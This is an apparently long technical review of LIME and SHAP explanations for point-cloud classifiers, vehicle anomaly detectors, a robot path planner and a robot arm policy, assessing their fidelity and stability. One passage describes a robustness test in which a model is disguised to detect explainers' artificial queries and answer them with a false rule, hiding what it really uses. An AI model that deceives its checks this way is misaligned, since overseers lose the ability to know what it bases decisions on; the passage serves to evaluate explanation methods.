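| 20 | 1,000 | 0.239 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 100 | 0.389 | −0.728 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.249 | 0.198 |
| 64 | 10,000 | 0.209 | 0.204 |
| 128 | 1,000 | 0.345 | 0.249 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.883 | – |

At the recommended setting, the surrogate accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in PointNet's scores. The 0.883 in the last row is not evidence of a good fit, because a model with 1,024 coefficients can fit almost any 1,000 samples. The explanations for that row also looked different from the others, which Tan and Kotthaus attribute to too few samples.

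PointNet's max pooling is one likely reason for the poor fit. Deleting one cluster has little effect if another supplies nearly the same maximum, but deleting both may change the score considerably, which a sum of separate effects cannot express. Switching to deletion alone to hide clusters made little difference, lowering adjusted R² from 0.241 to 0.237.

### Deleting the highlighted clusters

Tan and Kotthaus also ran a removal test to compare LIME with KernelSHAP and three gradient-based methods. They deleted the points with the most positive attributions, those with the most negative attributions, and random points, and recorded PointNet's score at each stage. Their plausibility score is

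p = −ρ(S₊ − S₀, S₋ − S₀)

where S₊, S₋ and S₀ are the scores after the positive, negative and random deletions, and ρ is the correlation over the stages. It is 1 if the positive and negative deletions have exactly opposite effects relative to random deletion.

| Method | 15% of points deleted | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.622 | 0.531 | 0.372 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.484 | 0.366 | 0.236 |
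| KernelSHAP | −0.205 | −0.257 | −0.256 |
| Plain gradients | −0.574 | −0.569 | −0.672 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.741 | −0.695 | −0.623 |

Tan and Kotthaus suggest that KernelSHAP did badly because it gives high weights to point clouds with only one cluster left, or about eight points in this case.

The plausibility score gives the same result for a correct explanation and one with every sign reversed, because reversing the signs swaps S₊ and S₋ and leaves their correlation unchanged. The underlying curves rule out such a reversal for LIME, since deleting positive points lowered PointNet's score and deleting negative points tended to raise it. These curves are better evidence for LIME than its R², because they show that the ranking has some bearing on the output even where the linear fit is poor. But the test somewhat favours LIME, whose surrogate was also fitted to clouds with deleted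 clusters.

### Kernel width, number of samples and clustering

In *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE*, Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024) varied LIME's settings on the same network and dataset. They also tested SMILE, which replaces LIME's cosine distance with a statistical distance between distributions of points. The fidelity tests used one airplane and 1,000 altered point clouds. The table gives adjusted R².

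| Clusters | LIME | SMILE, Wasserstein distance | SMILE, Anderson–Darling distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| 64 | 0.252 | 0.257 | 0.260 |
| 128 | 0.180 | 0.181 | 0.183 |

SMILE never led by more than 0.011, and both methods highlighted the same clusters. The number of clusters mattered far more than the choice of method. Adjusted R² fell as the number of clusters rose, the opposite of the trend over Tan and Kotthaus's 1,000 objects, so neither trend is reliable for a new object.

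The absolute errors also fell with more clusters, but because PointNet's output varied less, not because fidelity improved. The reported errors and R² values imply that the output's standard deviation fell from more than 0.2 with 32 clusters to less than 0.03 with 128. When the clusters are many and small, deleting half of them thins the airplane evenly and leaves its outline intact, so the output hardly changes and even a constant would predict it closely.

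Ahmadi and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling version because its fit stayed the same at every kernel width from 0.1 to 0.7. However, their figures suggest that the fit was stable because every sample had the same tiny weight. With 64 and 128 clusters, the weighted squared error is exactly 10⁻⁸ times the unweighted error, as it would be if the weights were equal. With equal weights, the method would be an ordinary unweighted regression, which is not local and does not depend on kernel width. That would also explain the mean error of almost zero, because the errors of an unweighted regression with a constant term average to zero.

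With 32 clusters, the highlighted clusters varied with fewer than 750 altered clouds and stayed the same above that number. That makes 750 a useful minimum for that airplane, but an object whose attributions are closer together would need more samples, as in the example of two close slopes.

### The Jaccard index and an inserted ball of points

To measure stability, Ahmadi and colleagues inserted a ball of 30 points at different places on the airplane and used the Jaccard index to check whether the most important clusters stayed the same.

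Suppose LIME highlights the nose, the tail, both wing tips and both engines. After the insertion, the ball replaces the nose on the list. The two lists share five clusters and contain seven distinct clusters in total, so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

LIME and SMILE both averaged 0.78 over ten altered airplanes, the same score as two lists of eight clusters with seven in common. The tail and wings generally stayed on the list, but in some cases the ball became the most important cluster.

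Ahmadi and colleagues consider 0.78 acceptable, but it is hard to say what a good score would be. The ball has about as many points as one of 32 clusters, so it is not a negligible change. If PointNet's output depended on the ball, a faithful explanation had to include it. Deleting the ball and querying PointNet again would have shown whether the output depended on it. Ahmadi and colleagues also do not report repeated explanations of the unaltered airplane, so some of the variation may come from LIME's random sampling.

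### The "person" class

Ahmadi and colleagues then examined the "person" class, which matters most for a vehicle's safety. They count only 18 such objects in ModelNet40's test set. PointNet classified 11 of them (61%) correctly, compared with 89.2% for all classes. Most of the figures hold something like a sword or a gun, and PointNet had trouble with those that stand normally with empty hands. On the correctly classified figures, SMILE highlighted the weapon along with the body. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that PointNet relies on the weapons and that the dataset is unsuitable for detecting people.

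Their conclusion is plausible because both the explanations and the errors support it. But it is not yet established, since they do not report deleting the weapons from the 11 correct figures or adding weapons to the other seven. Either test would take minutes. Tan and Kotthaus similarly attributed misclassified bathtubs to the network's use of the taps, but did not report deleting the taps to see whether the prediction changed.

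The finding concerns a set of CAD models, not any vehicle's pedestrian detector. A CAD model can supply points from every side of an object, whereas a lidar records only the surfaces facing it and returns fewer points from distant objects. Fragments may therefore be less unusual for a classifier trained on real scans. *InfoCons* (2025) describes a related method, OccAM, that explains detections of objects such as cars by repeatedly dropping points from the input.

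*Explainable LiDAR 3D Point Cloud Segmentation and Clustering* (2025) argues that surrogate heatmaps are redundant for networks that label every point, because the output already highlights regions of the scan. This argument seems hasty, because an attribution could show which other points influenced a point's label, and the output shows only the label itself.

### Explaining detectors of false vehicle messages

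Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah (2024) compared SHAP and LIME on two datasets in *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*. The VeReMi dataset has 993,834 records from simulated vehicles, some of which send false messages. Its six features are position and speed in three directions. The Sensor dataset has 10,000 records and ten features, including speed, lane alignment and message format. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) and AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers.

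They used six measures:

- Descriptive accuracy is the drop in the model's accuracy after removing the features ranked highest.
- Sparsity is the share of features with low scores, averaged over all thresholds for "low".
- Stability is the share of top features that stay the same between runs.
- Efficiency is the time needed for the explanations.
- Robustness is resistance to a model built to mislead the explanation.
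- Completeness is the share of records whose predicted class changes when the top features change.

Nazat and colleagues awarded SHAP the first three measures and LIME efficiency and robustness, with no winner for completeness.

Descriptive accuracy resembles a removal test, but the algorithm retrains the model after each removal. It therefore measures how much the retrained model depends on the feature, not how much the original model did. If two features carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy, even if the original model relied on it entirely. On VeReMi, removing the top four features lowered most models' accuracy to about 68% with SHAP's ranking and 67% with LIME's. That is about the same as labelling every vehicle normal, which would be correct for 66.8% of the records. LIME's ranking did worse than SHAP's only for the random forest, which still had 75% accuracy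 after the removal.

The completeness test changes the top five features in the original model's input, so it is more direct evidence of what the model bases its decisions on. On VeReMi, changing the features SHAP ranked highest altered the predicted class for 80% of normal records and 90% of anomalous ones, while LIME's figure was 90% for both. On the Sensor data, both methods reached 100% for normal records, and for anomalous records SHAP reached 90% and LIME 80%. But VeReMi has only six features, so the top five in any two rankings can differ by at most one feature, and Nazat and colleagues report no comparison with features chosen at random.

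### Stability scores for SHAP and LIME

To measure stability, Nazat and colleagues ran each method three times. They defined the score as |A ∩ B| / k, where A and B are the top k features of two runs, with k = 3 for VeReMi and k = 5 for the Sensor data. They calculated it both for a single record and for rankings averaged over many records. The table gives the mean of their scores for the six models.

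| Dataset | Explanations | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi | One record | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| VeReMi | Many records | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Sensor | One record | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sensor | Many records | 0.72 | 0.56 |

SHAP was more stable than LIME on average, but not for every model. For one Sensor record, SHAP scored 1.00 and LIME 0.20 on the nearest-neighbour classifier, but on the decision tree SHAP scored 0.40 and LIME 0.60.

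These scores are less impressive than they look, because two runs that each picked three of VeReMi's six features at random would share half of them on average and score 0.5. The SVM also inflates SHAP's result. On VeReMi, it had 67% accuracy and 100% recall for normal vehicles, so it had learned almost nothing and labeled practically every vehicle normal. SHAP's perfect stability and its best sparsity score (0.95) both came from explaining this model.

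SHAP's variation for a single record is also surprising, because with six or ten features its software can evaluate every combination. The same model, record and background data should therefore give the same attributions each time. New background data or a retrained model in each run would explain the variation. If either changed, the scores for SHAP and LIME reflect that change as well as the random sampling of altered inputs.

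*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) uses "stability" to cover changes in the input, the sampling, the run or the model. The 0.78 for the airplane and the scores for the anomaly detectors measure different kinds of stability, because Ahmadi and colleagues changed the input, while Nazat and colleagues repeated the explanation. The formulas also differ. For lists of equal length, a shared fraction s corresponds to a Jaccard index of s/(2 − s), so a score of 0.67 on VeReMi corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.5. Tan and Kotthaus did not measure stability.

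### A detector with a known decision basis

The robustness test by Nazat and colleagues is the only test in these three studies in which it was known in advance what the model based its decisions on. They built a model that used a single feature, which was the x-coordinate for VeReMi and the message format for the Sensor data. Both SHAP and LIME consistently ranked this feature first, though a single-feature model is about the easiest kind to explain.

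They then disguised the model with the method of Slack and colleagues, which adds a second classifier that tries to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that SHAP and LIME create. The disguised model applies the original rule to real records and a false rule, based on an invented, irrelevant feature, to artificial ones. Its predictions for real vehicles stay the same, but most of the queries that SHAP and LIME use to build an explanation go to the false rule.

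On VeReMi, both methods usually ranked the irrelevant feature first, often with the x-coordinate second. On the Sensor data, the disguise also worked against SHAP, but LIME resisted it better over repeated trials. The disguise depends on how well the second classifier detects artificial records, measured by its F1 score. On VeReMi, SHAP began to fail at F1 scores above about 0.4 and LIME above about 0.6. On the Sensor data, both began to fail above about 0.7.

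Nazat and colleagues argue that an analyst could still spot the deception because the true feature ranks near the top. But an analyst who did not know the true feature would have no reason to prefer the second-ranked feature to the first. The result matters most when a supplier has a motive to hide what its model uses. It does not show how often SHAP or LIME would be wrong about an honest detector.

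The Sensor data could have provided a test of explanation fidelity. Nazat and colleagues list a normal range for each reading, such as 50 to 90 mph for speed, and a vehicle with a reading outside its range can count as anomalous. AdaBoost classified at least 99% of the test records correctly, so its predictions must closely match the labels. If a vehicle has exactly one reading out of range, a good explanation of AdaBoost's output should rank that reading first. Resetting that reading to a normal value and querying the model again would show whether the prediction depended on it.

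## LIME applied to a mobile robot's path planner

A mobile robot's local path planner steers it around obstacles on the way to a goal. *Explainable Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, 2025) cites 2022 work by Halilovic and Lindner that used LIME to estimate how much each obstacle contributes to the robot's behaviour. Unlike a trained classifier, the planner is a written algorithm, and its map is a list of obstacles, so an engineer can check an explanation by deleting an obstacle, running the planner again and comparing the two plans.

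### The cost map and the planner

Many mobile robots use the navigation software of ROS (Robot Operating System), an open-source platform. A global planner computes a route to the goal, and a local planner repeatedly plans the next few metres. Both read a cost map, a grid that marks where obstacles hinder or block movement. In the version that *BSL* (2024) describes, each cell holds 0 if free, 1 to 254 if occupied and 255 if unknown. One layer stores the known floor plan, another stores obstacles the sensors detect, and an inflation layer raises the values around obstacles so that the robot keeps its distance. The local cost map depends mainly on current laser scans, as *Imagination-augmented Navigation Based on 2D Laser Sensor Observations* (2022) points out, so it can include a chair that someone has just moved.

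The planner is TEB (Timed Elastic Band). According to TU Dortmund's *Timed Elastic Band Online Trajektorienoptimierung*, it optimises the robot's path and timing together to find a fast trajectory that avoids obstacles and stays within the robot's movement limits. Mowito's tuning guide, *Step 5-C : Controller*, adds that TEB optimises several routes in parallel, such as one on each side of an obstacle, and can switch to whichever is currently best. Removing an obstacle can therefore change the plan abruptly, and a linear surrogate fits abrupt changes poorly.

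### From obstacles to coefficients

In 2024, Halilović and Krivić, in *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, set out the method in full.

1. SLIC, an algorithm for finding superpixels, divides the obstacles in the local cost map into segments. A segment may be a whole obstacle or part of one, such as a stretch of wall.
2. LIME removes a random selection of segments by replacing them with free space, many times over.
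3. TEB computes a new local plan for each altered map. The global plan, the robot's outline and its current velocities stay the same.
4. LIME fits its weighted linear model to the results, with one coefficient per segment.

The output being explained is the deviation of the local plan from the global plan. Halilović and Krivić define it as a sum of minimal point-to-point distances, which presumably means

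y = Σ min ‖p − q‖

where the sum runs over the points p of the local plan and the minimum over the points q of the global plan. A positive coefficient means that the segment increases the deviation, and the method colours it green on the map. Segments with negative coefficients are red, and larger coefficients get stronger colours.

This output leaves out much of what the planner decides. The deviation is the same for a detour to the left and an equal detour to the right, so the explanation cannot show why the robot chose one side. The output also doesn't measure speed. If a person steps onto the route and the robot brakes without leaving its line, the deviation is close to zero with or without the person, so LIME gives the person an attribution of about zero even though the person made the robot stop.

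The sum also depends on the number of points in the plan. A detour that runs 0.5 metres from the global plan has a deviation of 10 metres with 20 points and 15 metres with 30. TEB can automatically change the number of points in its trajectory and adjusts the time between them as it optimises, so removing an obstacle might change y even if the robot's path stays the same. Dividing by the number of points would correct this.

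### Three situations in a laboratory

Halilović and Krivić tested the method on a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, in three situations at a doorway.

In the first case, the doorway was clear but the robot was too close to the right wall. LIME coloured the right wall green and the left wall red. Halilović and Krivić interpret this as the right wall pushing the robot off its route and the left wall keeping it near the route, so that together they squeeze it through the door.

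In the second situation, a chair blocked the doorway, and TEB could not connect the start and end of its local plan. The chair was green because the robot would have followed the global plan without it. The wall was red because, without it, TEB could have found a complete detour, which would have deviated more. The red wall therefore helped the robot stay on course in the first situation but helped trap it in the second. Someone looking at the coloured map could not tell which was happening, because a small deviation can mean either that the robot is on course or that it is stuck.

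In the third, a rubbish bin suddenly blocked one of two doorways, and the robot took the other. The explanation coloured both obstacles near the route green, the round one more strongly. Halilović and Krivić conclude that the robot would follow the global plan without the round obstacle, and would still deviate from it, but less, without the rectangular one.

Both claims are about removing one obstacle while the others stay. A LIME coefficient doesn't establish either claim, because it is an average over many maps, most of which lack several obstacles at once. Running TEB once for each obstacle, with only that obstacle removed, would show whether the claims are true. The evidence for the explanations is that they look sensible in three situations. Halilović and Krivić do not report the single-obstacle runs, an R² or any other measure of the surrogate's fidelity, or the results of explaining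 the same map twice.

Halilović and Krivić measured run time, which rose linearly with the number of altered maps. TEB's calculations took the largest share of that time, while SLIC ran only once per explanation. TEB produces a new plan every 200 milliseconds, and LIME was too slow to explain every plan, even with few altered maps. Halilović and Krivić mention that using few maps affects the quality of the explanation but do not measure by how much.

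### Two obstacles that force the same detour

Suppose a bin and a chair stand one behind the other in a doorway, and either of them alone is enough to block it. The robot goes through another door, with a deviation of 4 metres. If both obstacles were gone, the deviation would be 0. Let LIME try each of the four possible maps once, with equal weights. The least-squares surrogate is

g = 1 + 2 × bin + 2 × chair

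where each variable is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is not.

| Bin | Chair | Deviation of TEB's plan (m) | Surrogate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 4 | 5 |
| Removed | Present | 4 | 3 |
| Present | Removed | 4 | 3 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 1 |

The surrogate credits each obstacle with 2 metres, as does SHAP if it uses an empty map as its background. Both obstacles would be green, which by Halilović and Krivić's definition means that the plan would deviate less without that segment. This is false for both, because removing only the bin or only the chair changes nothing. The surrogate's R² is 0.67, higher than many of the values LIME reached on point clouds.

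Narrowing the kernel does not solve the problem. With the narrow kernel from the speed example (σ = 0.5), the map without obstacles hardly affects the fit, and both coefficients shrink to 0.07 metres. These values are close to the effect of removing one obstacle, but they attribute almost none of the detour to the two obstacles that together cause all of it.

Halilovic describes a robot that explains itself by suggesting that people move an object out of its way. If it chose the object from these coefficients, someone could move the bin and the robot would still take the detour. Halilovic also reports that in most situations people prefer explanations that combine a picture with text. But a sentence such as "without the bin, I would go straight on" makes a definite prediction that a coefficient does not support.

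### Checking an explanation by rerunning the planner

Rerunning the planner with each obstacle removed in turn would show that neither the bin nor the chair is necessary for the detour. Rerunning it with each obstacle placed alone on an otherwise empty map would show that either one alone is sufficient. For a map with ten segments, this takes 22 runs, ten of each kind plus one with the full map and one with an empty map. Running all 1,024 combinations of segments would also be feasible offline and would remove LIME's random sampling.

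These reruns are easier to interpret than most removal tests because free floor is an ordinary input for a planner. Some removals are still unrealistic. If SLIC cuts a wall into pieces, removing one piece opens a gap that the real wall doesn't have, and the planner may route the robot through it. If the planner reads the inflation layer, each rerun must also recompute that layer, or the planner will keep avoiding the place where the obstacle stood.

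The reruns also keep the global plan fixed, so the explanation covers only the local planner's response. Moving a real obstacle could change the global plan too, because the global planner has its own cost map.

Halilović and Krivić require a deterministic planner, so that differences between plans come from the obstacles and not from chance, and they therefore exclude sampling-based planners. This seems stricter than necessary for LIME, since a regression can average out random variation if it has enough samples. For a direct check, an engineer could run a sampling-based planner several times on each map and compare the averages, though this would take longer.

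### A generative network that imitates LIME

To speed up the explanations, Halilović and Krivić trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to draw LIME's coloured maps. In a GAN, a generator network produces images and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones, which here are LIME's maps. The generator's input is an image of the cost map with the robot's position and both plans drawn on it. Its training rewards it when the discriminator classifies its output as real and penalises the average pixel difference between that output and LIME's map.

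LIME generated the data offline, with 240 pairs of images for training, 60 for validation and 60 for testing. Once trained, the GAN took 0.25 seconds on average to produce an explanation, plus a one-time 0.36 seconds to load. That is four explanations per second, while TEB makes five plans per second. The GAN's speed does not depend on the number of obstacles or altered maps, because it never runs the planner.

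Halilović and Krivić give no figure for the GAN's accuracy. They judged its pictures by eye and found blurred edges, duller greens and, in the second situation, different colours on less important parts of the right wall. They consider these distortions harmless, but the strength of a colour represents the size of a coefficient, so a duller green indicates a smaller attribution. They could have counted how often the GAN and LIME gave the strongest colour to the same segment in the 60 test maps. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error would be about four percentage points.

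Even perfect agreement with LIME would not make the GAN faithful to the planner, because the GAN approximates an approximation. For one segment, let D be the effect of removing it, L its LIME coefficient and G the value that the GAN's colour represents. Then

|G − D| ≤ |G − L| + |L − D|

For the bin in the example with two obstacles, D is 0 and L is 2 metres. If the GAN exaggerates the colour so that G is 2.5 metres, G differs from L by 0.5 metres but from D by 2.5 metres. If G is 1.5 metres, the GAN's error partly cancels LIME's, but nobody could tell this by comparing the GAN with LIME alone.

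The GAN can also go out of date if an engineer changes TEB's settings, because it still draws what it learned from the old planner, whereas LIME queries the new one. The image leaves out the robot's velocities, which TEB uses. Halilović and Krivić acknowledge that the GAN may need retraining for each type of robot and that they did not systematically test it in very complex surroundings.

Rerunning the planner could be about as fast for a map with few obstacles. If one run took 10 milliseconds, the 22 runs for ten segments would take 0.22 seconds, and the results would come directly from the planner.

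### A decision tree that imitates a marine vehicle

Explaining an imitation of a system instead of the system itself caused a visible error in another project, which did measure fidelity. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023), Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict which of six behaviours an uncrewed boat was carrying out, such as surveying an area or avoiding an obstacle. The tree is a global surrogate, a single model that covers all decisions. It uses five variables, including the current objective and whether the boat has found an obstacle.

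The tree matched the boat's behaviour in 89.8% of cases in cross-validation on 5,056 records from ten simulated missions. In a trial with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, it matched 99% of 1,331 records. The trial was easier in one respect, because the boats never had to hold their position, which the tree sometimes confused with other behaviours in simulation. A neural network trained on the same five variables scored 89.9% in simulation, so a more flexible surrogate made almost no difference. This supports Gavriilidis and colleagues' suspicion that the boat's software also uses an internal state that the five variables do not record.

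They then applied SHAP to the tree, not to the boat's software. In one case the boat was already surveying, but the tree predicted that it was in transit, and the generated sentence described it as still moving towards the survey area. The Shapley values explained this wrong prediction, but they were identical to those from an earlier moment when the boat was in transit, so they gave no sign of the error.

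The published Shapley values also seem to explain the wrong behaviour. By local accuracy, they should add up to the difference between the tree's output and its average output. They add up to −0.3346 both when the tree predicts transit and when it predicts obstacle avoidance, and to −0.3339 when it predicts a survey. Three different behaviours would be unlikely to give such similar totals. Most likely, the software explained the same behaviour every time, one to which the tree gave a probability of about zero in all three cases. If so, the values show why the tree ruled out that behaviour, and Gavriilidis and colleagues were wrong to read them as the causes of the behaviour it predicted.

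## SHAP applied to a robot arm that moves a lever

In 2021, researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used SHAP to explain a neural network that controls a small robot arm to move a lever. They applied SHAP directly to the network rather than to an imitation of it. Many of the network's inputs depend on one another, because the angles of the arm's joints determine where its hand is. SHAP usually fills in missing inputs as if they were independent, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

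### The policy and its training

In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), Remman and Lekkas trained a policy for the OpenMANIPULATOR-X, an arm with four joints and a gripper. The policy receives 20 numbers: the angles and velocities of the joints, the position of the lever's base, the distance from the hand to that base, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs four actions, three that turn joints and one that opens or closes the gripper. The first joint, which rotates the whole arm about its base, stays still.

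Each episode starts with the lever at a random angle between −1 and 1 radian and a random target at least 0.4 radians away. The reward is −1 at every step until the lever is within 0.025 radians (about 1.4°) of the target, when it becomes 0. An untrained policy seldom reaches the target, so it learns little from this reward. Remman and Lekkas therefore used Hindsight Experience Replay, which also stores each attempt as if the angle the lever reached had been the target. They trained the policy for 1,500 episodes in PyBullet, a fast simulator, and for another 300 in Gazebo, which is slower but closer to the real arm.

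They then ran five episodes on the physical arm without further training. The policy performed worse than in simulation. It pushed the lever too far in three episodes, and in one of them it then gripped the lever's base instead of the lever.

### What SHAP attributed to each observation

Remman and Lekkas explained every step of the first real episode and used the other four as background data. They used Deep SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the layers of a neural network instead of treating it as a black box. The lever's current angle and its target angle had the largest attributions, followed by the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever's base. The joint angles had small attributions, even though three of the four actions turn those joints.

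Remman and Lekkas suspected that the problem came from SHAP's assumption that the inputs are independent. But the joint angles and the position of the lever's base together determine the distance from the hand to the lever. If SHAP keeps the distance and takes the joint angles from another moment, the network may receive an impossible combination of readings, such as a folded arm with its hand at the lever.

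The small attributions to the joint angles may still be correct. Joint angles are expected to matter because a controller needs to know the arm's pose, but this network could get the pose from either the joint angles or the distances. If it uses mainly the distances, it has little need for the joint angles.

The choice of background data causes a separate problem. A wooden plate held the lever's base in place, and Remman and Lekkas measured the base's position by hand and gave it to the policy as a constant. Every background input therefore contains the same position as the input being explained. Replacing it with a background value does not change the input, so its attribution must be zero even if the policy relies on it heavily. The target angle also stays constant within an episode, so the background contains only four targets.

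Remman and Lekkas concede that the plots gave them little reason to trust the policy either more or less. They did not run a removal test.

### Marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values

The three versions of SHAP use the same Shapley formula but define v(S), the output when only the features in S are known, differently. Let x_S be the actual values of those features and X_R the unknown values of the rest. Then

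marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

causal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Marginal SHAP, which KernelSHAP normally computes, draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP draws them only from situations that match the known values, so a known hand position restricts the joint angles to those that put the hand there. Causal SHAP draws the values that would result if someone set the known features to x_S, an intervention denoted by "do". Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes.

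*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020), which introduced the causal version, divides each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the missing features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. Marginal SHAP includes only direct effects.

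A model that predicts bicycle rentals illustrates the difference. On one day in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to the temperature. Causal SHAP also attributed part of them to the season, which affects the temperature, so its explanations distinguished the cool October day from the mild December one.

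A full causal model is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues require only a partial causal ordering. The user sorts the features into groups, with causes before effects, and states why the features within each group are related. The method goes through the groups in order and draws values for the missing features in each one, given the values in all earlier groups. It also uses the known values in the same group if the features there influence one another, but not if a hidden common cause relates them, because setting one feature would then leave the others unchanged.

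### Two sensors that always agree

Let two sensors, a and b, always give the same reading, and let a controller compute the command

f(a, b) = a + 10(a − b)

In normal operation the difference is zero and the command equals the reading. Suppose both sensors read 1 and the background reading is 0.

Marginal SHAP changes one sensor at a time. With only a known, the command is 1 + 10(1 − 0) = 11. With only b known, it is 0 + 10(0 − 1) = −10. With both known, it is 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

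φ for a = ½ × [(11 − 0) + (1 − (−10))] = 11
φ for b = ½ × [(−10 − 0) + (1 − 11)] = −10

With conditional SHAP, a reading of 1 from one sensor implies that the other also reads 1. The command is therefore 1 once either sensor is known, and each sensor's attribution is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5.

The causal values depend on how the sensors are connected. If both measure the same quantity independently, setting a has no effect on b, and the causal values equal the marginal ones. If b copies the signal from a, setting a to 1 also sets b to 1, but setting b leaves a at 0. Asymmetric SHAP counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

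| Version of SHAP | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 11 | −10 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, sensors with a common cause | 11 | −10 |
| Causal, b copies a | 6 | −5 |
| Asymmetric, b copies a | 1 | 0 |

An engineer worried about sensor failure should use the marginal values. If b drops to 0 while a still reads 1, the command rises from 1 to 11. If a drops to 0 while b still reads 1, the command falls to −10. A removal test subtracts the command without a sensor from the command with it, which gives exactly the marginal attributions of −10 for b and 11 for a. An engineer who used the conditional values would wrongly expect the loss of one sensor to halve the command.

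The conditional values are better for describing normal operation. The marginal values suggest that the two sensors push the command strongly in opposite directions, which never happens while both sensors work. The conditional values show that the command follows a reading that the two sensors share. But they would be the same for a safe controller that outputs a and ignores b, so an engineer cannot use them to detect the danger.

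The conditional values also depend on how closely the sensors agree. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for linear models with two standardised inputs whose correlation is ρ. For this controller, the formula gives

φ for a = 11 − 10.5ρ
φ for b = −10 + 10.5ρ

When the correlation ρ is 1, both conditional attributions are 0.5. They are 0.71 and 0.29 at ρ = 0.98, and 1.55 and −0.55 at ρ = 0.90. If a controller amplifies small differences between its sensors, a small error in the estimated correlation can therefore reverse the sign of b's attribution.

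### A causal ordering for the lever

In a second study, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021), Remman, Strümke and Lekkas compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP. They trained a new policy with the same four actions but only eight inputs, mainly to make the attributions easier to read. They sorted the inputs into four groups, from causes to effects:

1. the target angle;
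2. the angles of the three moving joints;
3. the opening of the gripper and the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever;
4. the lever's current angle.

They assumed that the features within each group influence one another and have no hidden common cause.

They acknowledge two faults in this ordering. The software requires every feature to have a place in it, so they had to include the target angle even though they considered it independent of the other inputs. They put the target angle first so that the other features' indirect effects would not pass through it. The ordering also treats the joint angles as a cause of the gripper's opening, which may not be true, because the software could not represent two features that affect a third but not each other.

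The claim that the target is independent of the other inputs is doubtful. The policy moves the arm according to the target, so later joint and lever angles depend on it. By the end of a successful episode, the lever's angle nearly equals the target. The target therefore plausibly affects the other inputs over an episode, even though it cannot affect readings taken at the same instant.

### How KernelSHAP and causal SHAP differed

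Remman and colleagues recorded 15 episodes on the real arm and chose three moments to explain: the arm pushing the lever with its gripper closed, grasping the lever, and pulling it. They removed the two episodes that contained these moments and used the other 13 as background data.

| Moment | Larger attributions with KernelSHAP | Larger attributions with causal SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Distances to the lever; lever angle, slightly | Joint angles |
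| Grasping | Lever angle; distances, in most cases | Joint angles, in most cases |
| Pulling | Distances to the lever | Joint angles |

The difference was clearest during the pull. With KernelSHAP, the two distances accounted for more than half the total size of the attributions for three of the four actions. Some exceptions occurred during the grasp, when one joint angle had about the same attributions with both methods and another had a larger attribution with KernelSHAP for the action that moves the wrist.

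Both methods indicated that, during the push, the gripper's opening hardly affected the joint movements and all inputs but one favoured keeping the gripper closed. Their attributions for the target angle were also similar at all three moments. Remman and colleagues take this as a sign that causal SHAP detected that the target has only a direct effect. The similarity shows at most that the estimated indirect effect was small in these data.

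They conclude that causal SHAP can produce explanations that agree better with human intuition, since a controller needs the positions of the joints it moves. But the assumed causal ordering favours this result. When causal SHAP sets the joint angles, the distances and the lever's angle change in response, and the method attributes the effects of those changes to the joints. When it sets the distances, the joint angles don't change. The shift of credit towards the joints is therefore largely a result of the assumptions and is weak evidence that the network relies on the joint angles.

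Causal SHAP gave the lever's angle the lowest attributions overall, although grasping the lever requires knowing where it is. Remman and colleagues call this curious and suspect that causal SHAP assigned some of the angle's attribution to features earlier in the ordering. The ordering itself is wrong while the hand is still approaching, because turning the joints moves the lever only once the hand holds it. A single ordering for the whole episode cannot represent this change.

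Remman and colleagues compared the methods by reading plots and did not measure fidelity or stability. An engineer could test how much the policy relies on a joint angle by freezing that reading at an earlier value, leaving the other inputs as recorded, and rerunning the network. This tests the same kind of change as marginal SHAP and doesn't require the robot. Repeating causal SHAP with a different ordering would show how much of the explanation comes from the ordering.

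### True to the model or true to the data

The best argument for marginal SHAP is that an explanation of a model should not credit an input the model ignores. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider two binary inputs that are always equal, and a model that returns the first. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional SHAP splits this difference equally, giving each input 0.25, while marginal SHAP gives the second input zero.

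Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the model. The two features may always be equal in the world, but anyone can feed the model unequal numbers, and the output depends only on those numbers. Setting one input does not change the others, so on this view the causal version is the same as the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues therefore argue that Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation was right and their conditional definition was wrong.

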